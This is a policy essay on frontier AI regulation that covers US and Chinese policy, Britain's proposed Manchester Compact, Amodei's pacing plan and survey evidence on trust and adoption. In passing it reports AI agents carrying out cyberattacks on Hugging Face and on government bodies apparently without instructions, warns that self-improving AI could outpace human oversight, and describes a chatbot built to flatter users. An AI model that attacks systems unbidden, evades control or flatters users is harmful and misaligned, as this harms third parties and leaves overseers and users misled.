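On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to need special care. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using the order to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still called it "a marked change" from his largely hands-off approach, and Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The tests cover cyber capabilities, so a model could pass them and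 still help someone make a biological weapon.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. One of his reasons for wanting to slow down was a July cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that slowing down would be worth the downsides and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

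Trump pushed back against safety regulation three times in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). In the post that gave the article its title, he wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

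Sacks gave a better argument for leaving the matter to companies. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He thought they had a selfish reason to do so, because a company whose product enables a very damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the fear of being sued makes it account for at most a fifth of that damage.

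By November Trump had softened, telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and saying he was open to working on them with Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. But he said the rules must not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen, eleven days after the interview aired, he again opposed global regulation, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

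Trump's administration has never left the industry alone. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, and on 16 November it tightened the limits on China's access to American chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Lautier writes in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, a French report, that Trump said in the CBS interview that he had told the head of one big AI company to prepare for prison. But Trump has resisted general rules that bind every American developer. If businesses need certainty, this is an odd way to favour them, because a company can plan around a published duty more easily than around one president's discretion.

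### China's answer and its own rules

Chinese officials criticised Amodei's essay, though they might have been expected to welcome it if restraint in the United States benefits China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, the ministry wanted countries to develop AI in an open and inclusive way.

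Their reaction doesn't prove that China would lose if the United States slowed down alone. Amodei had asked for China's cooperation on the pace of AI development while also asking Washington to keep China behind on chips, and a country has little reason to accept limits that keep it in second place. Beijing could dislike that offer and still benefit from an American pause.

Trump also told CBS that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). His interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. China does regulate AI. Since August 2023 it has required companies whose public generative AI services could shape opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Vesti's Bulgarian-language *Китай отговори* (2026) reports that Beijing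 has written AI oversight into its cybersecurity law and enforces strict rules at home, but is unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier while complying with binding rules that have no federal equivalent in the United States. This counts against the idea that any binding rule makes a country lose the race. But it is weaker evidence about rules on frontier risks, because China's best-known rules mainly govern what reaches the public. The 2023 measures do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public, so they would not slow a laboratory training something dangerous in private. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that AI threatens both critical infrastructure and political and ideological security. A rule meant to protect political and ideological security may not make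 anyone outside the Communist Party safer.

The United States and China have nevertheless agreed on some narrow measures. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, in a statement from the official news agency quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The leaders also agreed that a person must be involved in any major military operation. Bessent saw no conflict between that agreement and competition. Setting up an incident channel and sharing testing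 methods slow neither country much, which is probably why these measures came first.

### Whether the winner could control what it built

The benefits of winning all depend on the winner being able to control its AI. An army gains nothing from a system that ignores its orders, and beating China won't stop a country's most advanced agents from attacking companies without instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American developer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, though it isn't certain, that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

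Suppose a country that races to build AI has an 80 per cent chance of leading but only a 70 per cent chance of controlling what it builds. If it takes more care, it has a 60 per cent chance of leading and a 95 per cent chance of control. Its chance of both leading and staying in control is 56 per cent if it races and 57 per cent if it is careful, but racing raises the chance that it leads with a system it can't control from 3 to 24 per cent. These figures are invented, and others would favour racing, particularly if a careless rival were likely to lose control too. The example shows only that the chance of leading is the wrong thing to maximise.

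People who put advantage first can argue that the leading country is best placed to be careful. A country 18 months ahead can spend six months on testing and still be a year ahead, while a country that is level with its rival falls behind if it tests for a week. Bessent made a related point after Shenzhen when he said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Amodei's essay similarly argues that the lead from chip controls would give American developers time to slow down.

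This reply is good, but it justifies a lead only if someone uses the lead to be careful. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", while claiming a lead of at least a year. His June order asks developers for up to 30 days of that lead, and they can refuse.

Companies can't easily use the country's lead on their own either. Several American developers compete with one another, so one that delays a model for six months may stay ahead of China and still lose its customers to an American rival. Sacks was right that a company doesn't need permission to slow down, but it would need some assurance that its American rivals would slow down too, and a rule that applies to all of them would provide it. Anyone who believes Trump's estimate of the lead should therefore consider a compulsory 30-day test a fairly small sacrifice.

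Australia can't make the same calculation because it has no frontier lead to give up. It could instead lose the investment Black describes, and a developer can move a planned data centre abroad much more easily than the United States can lose a year's advantage. Competitive pressure may therefore weigh more heavily on a middle power considering safety rules than on the country whose companies build the most dangerous systems.

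## The case that national interest is too narrow a guide

If Australia drops a safety rule to keep a data centre, Canada may drop one to win it. Each government could be right about its own people's interests, and the developer would still train its model under weaker rules than either country wanted. People who think national interest is too narrow a guide to frontier risks see this as the basic problem, and they want governments to agree on shared limits.

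Frontier harms can easily cross borders. Breese (2026) notes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that AI agents built by American companies attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada as well as the United States in 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not harm OpenAI's customers, so those customers had little reason to take their business elsewhere. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* calls this an externality, a harm to people outside the deal. The same is true of countries. The United States gains from its developers' speed, while some of the damage falls on Australians, who have no vote in American elections. A government that counts only the damage at home will take fewer precautions than the total damage would justify.

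Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that killed everyone, but one country's restraint might not be enough. Self-interest then gives each country a reason to want an agreement, but also to break it if it doubts that the others will comply.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concedes that its plan would give up America's lead, risk leaking sensitive information during inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It recommends the treaty anyway, arguing that racing to build superintelligence (AI smarter than people) is more dangerous.

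### Foreigners and future people

A country might have a duty to adopt strict rules even if the benefits at home never outweighed the burdens, because the people the rules protect matter whether or not the country gains from protecting them. In the most demanding version of this argument, a foreigner's life counts as much as a citizen's, since nobody chooses where to be born. Many voters would reject that version because they expect their government to put them first, as a client expects her lawyer to take her side.

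A weaker version of the case relies only on the ordinary rule against harming others. A country may spend its health budget on its own people, but it may not let its factories poison a river that flows into a neighboring country. Letting a developer release a model that helps someone start an epidemic abroad is more like allowing the poisoning than like keeping the health budget at home. This version places most of the duty on countries that build or host frontier AI, and much less on those that only use it.

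People who aren't born yet can't vote, sue or bargain, so a government has even less self-interested reason to consider them. But a harm isn't smaller because it comes later. If a country buries toxic waste that poisons a child a century from now, that child suffers as much as one poisoned today. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a further loss, because nobody would be there to suffer it. A government can leave that question open and still consider the interests of future people who will live with the AI it allows.

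The moral argument often appears alongside a national one. The full title of LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) extends the duty to generations "to come", but the article argues mainly from the danger to British citizens. That may be the easier way to persuade a British party, but it leaves open what Britain should do about a model that mostly endangers people elsewhere.

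The moral argument can also justify too much. The New Indian Express cites the philosopher Hans Jonas's 1979 rule that when the stakes are irreversible, the bad forecast should take precedence over the good one. It objects that a large enough loss would justify any pause, and that the people who want the pause are the ones who say how large the loss is. This is a good reason to want estimates from people who are neither campaigning for a pause nor selling AI.

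### The Manchester Compact

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, is one of the few organisations that can supply such estimates. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published on 30 November. They drew on three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups.

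Their main concern was recursive self-improvement. AI can do research that produces more capable AI, which can then do more research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that the term usually refers to full automation of this loop.

The Russian news page *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* gives the letter's figures. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was managing almost six eight-hour days' worth of agents' work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers, and that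 shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

The directors thought even partial automation was dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check the work, and any mistakes those systems miss could shape the next generation of models. The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

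The letter's most important point for the dispute over national interest is that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. A British rule about products sold in Britain would take effect only after the riskiest work had happened, probably in California, so Britain's safety would depend on what other countries required of their laboratories.

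Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates of its leaders' summit in Manchester as 27 and 28 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

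1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

A country could write the duties to report incidents and admit independent experts into law now. Keeping AI under control is a goal, and the institute itself says nobody can yet guarantee it for much stronger systems. Burnham has not said which models the compact would cover or what would happen to a company that ignored it, and none of the guardrails limits how fast developers may go. Before the G20 meets in Miami, the institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about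 automated research, and risk management.

### International principles before a British law

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government still hasn't introduced a bill to do this. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement on safeguards first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

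There is a reasonable case for that order. Most frontier development happens outside Britain, so a purely British law would miss much of the danger. If Britain alone limited how fast developers could improve their models, it would put itself at a disadvantage while laboratories elsewhere carried on. Common standards would also spare companies from following different rules in every country.

But at the 2026 Labour Party conference Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had given a different reason for not legislating. Breese reports that he claimed Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on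 unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. A shortage of British data centres also doesn't protect Britain from models trained abroad. Narayan argued that Britain didn't need a law, while Burnham's position is that agreement with other countries should come first. The change of reason suggests that the government may simply be reluctant to legislate.

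Governments can require incident reporting without waiting for the G20. California already requires it of the largest developers, and they still operate there. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so at least one frontier developer would find it hard to avoid a British law.

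The timing is another reason not to wait. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that using AI in research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but the leaders' summit is at the end of that year. Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait that long. The G20 also works by consensus, so if British duties have to wait for a G20 agreement, the least willing member can delay them. Its members include the United States, whose president rejects global AI rules, and in August the members agreed to the Carolina Principles, which discourage new AI regulators.

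Britain is acting alone to defend itself against attacks. After a cyberattack on its work and pensions ministry, Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled it and promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The latest budget added £500 million to test frontier models, improve cyber defence and protect schools, hospitals and councils. As the government describes it, the bill would require a hospital to report an attack by AI agents, but would not require the company that built the agents to report it.

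Burnham's order therefore makes sense for a limit on the speed of AI development, which depends on other countries joining in. For incident reports and independent checks, it looks more like delay. Supporters of international action can also support domestic laws. The LabourList article asked Britain to lead talks on a ban on superintelligence and to pass a law of its own, with the AI Security Institute as regulator.

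### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a speed limit in his two essays. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked for something similar in July 2026, when they called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want companies to stop training models, but to take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

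1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

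Anthropic committed to the first step straight away, and OpenAI followed. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison between these evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can limit what they see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has since written that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

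Amodei asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the day of Burnham's announcement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, which addresses the British institute's point about unreleased models. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators. For an initial 60 to 90 days, no company could use a much more capable new model to improve its successors, except for safety work. Once models reached certain capability levels, for which Amodei gave no figures, companies could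 go further only if safety had improved to match.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much delay such measures would cause. In Lifland's model, a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if it continued as AI research sped up. Postponing training by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

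Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and concludes that the slowdown probably requires an international agreement. If Amodei's year or two is enough, the United States could slow down for most of that time before China caught up, and its national interest might be nearly a sufficient guide. If Lifland is right, the United States would fall behind China long before the work was finished if it slowed down alone, and few governments would slow down for that long unless their rivals did too.

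Amodei wants an agreement with China. The New Indian Express describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, and doubts that anyone could verify the more ambitious ones. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. AI poses a similar problem, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

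China also has to want the agreement. The article cites a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In one version, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. The sprint ends in the model when the second country comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. Amodei spent three paragraphs on restricting chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The article adds that everything he proposes for slowing China would also slow countries in third place, such as India. His plan could make Indians safer, but it would make it harder for India to build its own frontier AI.

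He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but this doesn't apply to a pause that those states join. His other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely, would count against even a worldwide pause. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everybody took part.

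### Leicht's argument for national interest

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this kind of global ambition is a mistake outside the United States and China. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers and instead help their own countries cope with AI.

Leicht doesn't think middle powers have enough leverage. The European Union, whose AI Act is the main attempt to constrain foreign developers, has repeatedly delayed enforcing it. He expects that if a rule became burdensome, developers would enlist the American government to help them escape it. He argues that rules like these worked best when officials could settle them quietly, and that AI now gets too much political attention for that. He is equally doubtful about calls for "red lines" at the United Nations,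 because it cannot compel a great power that refuses. The distribution of computing power supports his view. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), in the Korea Times, puts the European Union's share at about 5 per cent of the world's capacity. The article recommends that middle powers pool their resources, but that would still leave them far behind.

Leicht also thinks the global approach does damage. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. At home, advocates appear to want to use their country's scarce influence on other countries' problems, so ministers stop listening to them on subjects where they could help.

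Leicht would rather they worked on defences against misuse, on what happens when income moves from local workers to American AI companies, and on preventing AI from setting off conflicts between countries. A middle power has its own reasons to care about all of these. Some of the benefits would also spread, since a defence that one country develops against engineered viruses could protect people in others. Leicht adds that a middle power that became strong by pursuing its own interests might one day have real influence over how others develop AI.

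This strategy rests the case for safety rules on national advantage, so the case fails when relaxing the rules would benefit the country more. Suppose advocates persuade a government to adopt safety rules because they are good for its own economy. A developer then offers the country a very profitable laboratory if the government relaxes the rules, and most of the added danger would fall on other countries. By the advocates' own argument, the government should accept. Leicht comes close to this reasoning when he criticises safety advocates for hesitating to support frontier AI development in Europe. He thinks the possibility that Europe might become another party to the race is a bad reason to hesitate. That follows if only Europe's advantage counts, but anybody who cares about the danger to the world has reason to take the possibility seriously.

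Leicht replies on practical grounds that even if preventing extinction is every small country's first national priority, as some advocates believe, nobody has had much success in convincing others. A moral argument that no government acts on doesn't protect foreigners either. He would also like a few organisations to keep making the global case, but he wants newer groups to be able to say publicly that they strongly disagree with those organisations. That would leave the global case with fewer allies when a country's interests conflict with the world's.

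His strategy is strongest for defences that a country would want anyway, as Britain's response to the attack on its pensions ministry suggests. It is weaker for rules on developers, where much of the benefit goes abroad. Even there, national interest may sometimes favour caution. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) predicted in November that fast progress would soon alarm American politicians enough that they would constrain it, with or without a deal with China. One of his reasons was that America's lead is large enough to allow this. If China caught up, that reason for caution would disappear, though the danger to everyone else would be at least as great.

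## Whether rules raise trust, and whether trust raises use

Leicht wants safety advocates in middle powers to argue from national advantage, as Charlton already does. Part of Charlton's case depends on safety rules making people trust AI more, and on that trust making them use it more. People who cite polls to support this often treat three different claims as one: that people want rules, that people say rules would make them trust or use AI more, and that rules change what people do. There is plenty of evidence that people want rules, but much weaker evidence that rules change behaviour, which is the claim the argument depends on.

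### People want rules

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG helped to fund it. Seventy per cent of respondents agreed that AI needs regulation, but only 43 per cent thought their own country's laws and safeguards were adequate. In the United States, 29 per cent thought so. India, at 48 per cent, was the only country where fewer than half wanted regulation.

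Survey questions about AI regulation are more informative when they mention a trade-off, because people can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked 1,928 UK adults several such questions in late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89 per cent wanted AI products held back "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Only 38 per cent thought it important to "keep up with other countries on AI, even if this means lighter rules".

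The Minderoo Foundation's campaign on AI safety asked 2,010 Australians about the same trade-off in January 2026. According to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 36 per cent chose "strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation", up from 28 per cent the previous August. Another 53 per cent preferred a "balanced approach" that would protect people and still allow innovation. The pollsters then asked that group which way they leaned. Including those answers, 69 per cent favoured strict rules and 22 per cent favoured minimal ones.

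The British and Australian questions both make strict rules sound effective. Respondents hear that the rules limit risk, but not by how much, or what they would lose through the delay. Both polls also come from organisations that want stronger regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder to lead respondents. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between invented proposals for regulating AI, shown in pairs. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That gap was about four times as large as the effect of who would be in charge or of whether the rules would be national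 or international.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2,012 Americans in the sample also preferred government to company control, which fits their government's policy poorly. They had no clear preference between national and international rules.

### What people say rules would do

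The Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank in Canberra, surveyed more than 2,300 Australians for research released in May 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*, reports that 70 per cent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. Nearly half said they were open to using AI but were waiting for safeguards. Another 40 per cent had already adopted it and would feel more comfortable if governance improved. Charlton was helping to launch this research when he said that making AI safe would increase adoption.

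British answers are similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes the sample more reliable than one made up of volunteers.

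In the Melbourne survey, 84 per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if "laws, regulations or policies are in place to govern responsible AI use". The same share said this about monitoring the system's accuracy and about training the staff who use it, and 86 per cent said it about a right to keep their data out of the system. Because nearly every safeguard scored about the same, the answers suggest that people like reassurance in general, and are little evidence of what a law would add. Checks by an independent third party, which British advocates of assurance favour, scored lowest at 74 per cent.

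People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Someone may sincerely say she would cycle to work if the council built a bike lane, and still drive once it opens. The Australian figures may reflect this. Tech Mirror, the institute's podcast, describes 45 per cent of Australians as "regulation-enabled adopters", who are open to AI but waiting for clear safeguards. Yet in the Safe AI Campaign's January survey, only 38 per cent said they did not use AI either at work or in their own time. If both surveys are roughly right, some of the people waiting for safeguards already use AI.

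The 70 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of what Australians think is missing from AI than of how many more would use it under stronger rules.

### Using AI without trusting it

People who trust AI tend to use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Trust can therefore account for about 23 per cent (0.48 squared) of the variation in use. People who thought their country's AI rules were adequate also trusted AI more (a correlation of 0.67) and used it more (0.45).

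These figures fit Charlton's argument, but they would look much the same if cause and effect were reversed. A person who uses a chatbot every day without trouble may come to trust it, and then conclude that the existing rules are good enough. Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what drives trust. Its strongest factor by far, which they call the institutional pathway, combines the belief that current safeguards are sufficient with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. A new law might affect that belief without affecting that confidence. The model also assumes the direction of cause and effect, so it can't show that a new law would raise trust.

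Changes over time are harder to fit into the argument. Gillespie's team had surveyed 17 of the same countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By the end of 2024, the share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54 to 67 per cent, with some of the largest increases in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Meanwhile, trust fell in most of these 17 countries, and opinion on whether the rules were adequate did not change overall.

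Australia is an extreme case of people using AI without trusting it. Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026) reports on an official privacy survey in which only 4 per cent of 1,511 people felt they could trust AI companies. But 58 per cent of Australians were using AI in January. Macdonald, in *Government light touch regulation*, thinks weak rules damage trust and wants much stronger ones for workplaces, but she accepts that distrust has not made Australians slow to adopt AI.

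One explanation is that people trust the product more than the company that makes it. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, 83 per cent of AI users considered AI's answers mostly or highly reliable. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65 per cent of people worldwide had faith in AI's technical ability, but only 52 per cent thought it safe and ethically sound. A student who wants help with an essay needs a useful answer and may not care much whether the company behaves well. Some people also feel they have little choice. Half of the employees in the Melbourne study feared being left behind if they didn't use AI. Safety rules mostly address the company's conduct and the system's safety, so they may raise the kind of trust that least affects individual use.

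Charlton could reply that use might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more, and these surveys don't rule that out. A stronger reply would be that personal use of a chatbot is the wrong test, because much of the economic gain depends on hospitals, banks and public bodies, which have to answer for their decisions. Parker cites research by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust in which a large majority of family doctors saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She adds that many British police forces have lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology without a proper legal framework.

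Doctors and police officers could face a complaint or a lawsuit if a system fails, so their caution supports Lord Clement-Jones's argument about unclear liability more than Charlton's argument about public trust.

### Labels, warnings and news of regulation

Experiments test cause and effect better than surveys because researchers can randomly assign who sees a safeguard. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals vouching for an AI system generally had no effect on trust. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted a seal showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood this kind least.

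Other experiments have found that a simple certification label raises both trust and people's stated willingness to use AI, particularly for serious matters such as medical diagnosis. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds it similarly mixed. It discusses the idea that a label can raise trust in a system until trust reaches a tipping point, after which the label adds nothing. If safety rules work in the same way, they would raise trust most in systems that people doubt.

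The finding about who issues the seal matters for governments. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll, 84 per cent of people were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. People with that concern may not find a government certificate very reassuring.

Some safeguards reduce trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot designed to flatter its users. Participants saw no label, a basic notice that they were dealing with AI, or a stronger warning about either the flattery or its effects. The basic notice made no detectable difference. Both stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their likelihood of returning to it, but hardly changed how much its advice influenced them.

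A rule requiring such warnings would give people accurate information, and their lower trust would be a sensible response. But the rule would reduce use a little, the opposite of what Charlton's argument predicts. It would also fail to protect people from the flattery if it kept influencing them, as it did in the experiment.

The experiment closest to the government's claim involved managers. According to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, researchers gave randomly chosen American managers one of four kinds of information:

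- a possible general law on AI, modelled on a bill before Congress;
- regulation by the agency responsible for their industry;
- existing law on accidents, employment and civil rights, as it applies to AI;
- data privacy rules like California's.

They then asked managers how many business processes, up to ten, they would use AI for in the following year. The average answer was about 3.4, and all four kinds of information lowered it. Managers also attached more importance to AI safety after reading about regulation. The trade-off was sharper in smaller firms and absent in the car and transport industries. In their hypothetical AI budgets, most groups moved two or three percentage points into strategy, mainly from staff training and software purchases.

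This is direct evidence against the idea that rules raise adoption, but it has several limits. The researchers recorded what managers said they intended to do and didn't check what they did. They ran the experiment before ChatGPT, when far fewer firms had experience of AI. They also told managers about duties and legal risks without mentioning that rules might make customers trust AI more, so the experiment mostly measured reactions to the burdens of regulation. Reminding managers of laws already in force also made them less willing to adopt AI, which suggests that uncertainty about liability was part of the problem. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, another paper on the same experiment, found that rules specific to an industry or agency had a smaller effect on adoption. This gives some support to governments that prefer to regulate sector by sector.

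A rough before-and-after comparison suggests that passing the European Union's AI Act did not by itself reassure Germans. The share who thought AI rules were adequate fell from 41 per cent in 2022 to 31 per cent at the end of 2024, while the EU finished negotiating the Act and brought it into force. Almost none of the Act's duties applied yet, so Germans had no results to judge.

In December 2025, Australia's government published a national AI plan without the mandatory guardrails it had been considering. Safe AI Campaign surveys found that 57 per cent of Australians used AI in August 2025 and 58 per cent in January 2026. The share who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits was 46 per cent both times. Dropping the guardrails had no visible effect on either figure, but the second survey came only weeks after the plan, and only 9 per cent of respondents had heard of the plan or of the new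 AI Safety Institute. Melbourne Business School reports that 90 per cent of Australians in the 2025 study were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their country. When so few people know about the rules, a rule would have to raise trust mainly by making the systems people use work better.

### High trust under different rules

Trust in AI is not highest in the countries with the strictest rules, which counts against the claim that strict rules produce trust. Among the 47 countries Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, Finland had the lowest trust, with 25 per cent of people willing to trust AI, even though it is covered by the European Union's AI Act. More than 60 per cent were willing to trust AI in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those were also the only four countries where most people said there was already too much AI regulation.

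Supporters of rules can point out that in all four of those countries, about two-thirds of people or more thought current safeguards were sufficient, while only 23 per cent of Finns did. On this reading, trust depends on whether people believe somebody has the risks under control, which may have little to do with how demanding the law is. China, where trust was high, fits this reading well. It has binding AI rules, and 49 per cent of its people were aware of some law or policy on AI, the highest share anywhere.

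This reply keeps the link between confidence in rules and trust, but it weakens the case for any particular rule, because a government could achieve the same confidence through a good public information campaign, a strong reputation, or control of what people read about AI's failures. Other differences between countries may also explain the pattern. For example, people in emerging economies reported more training in AI and more benefits from it. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between richer and poorer countries remained after they allowed for age and education, but many other causes are possible, such as faster economic growth or greater confidence in technology companies.

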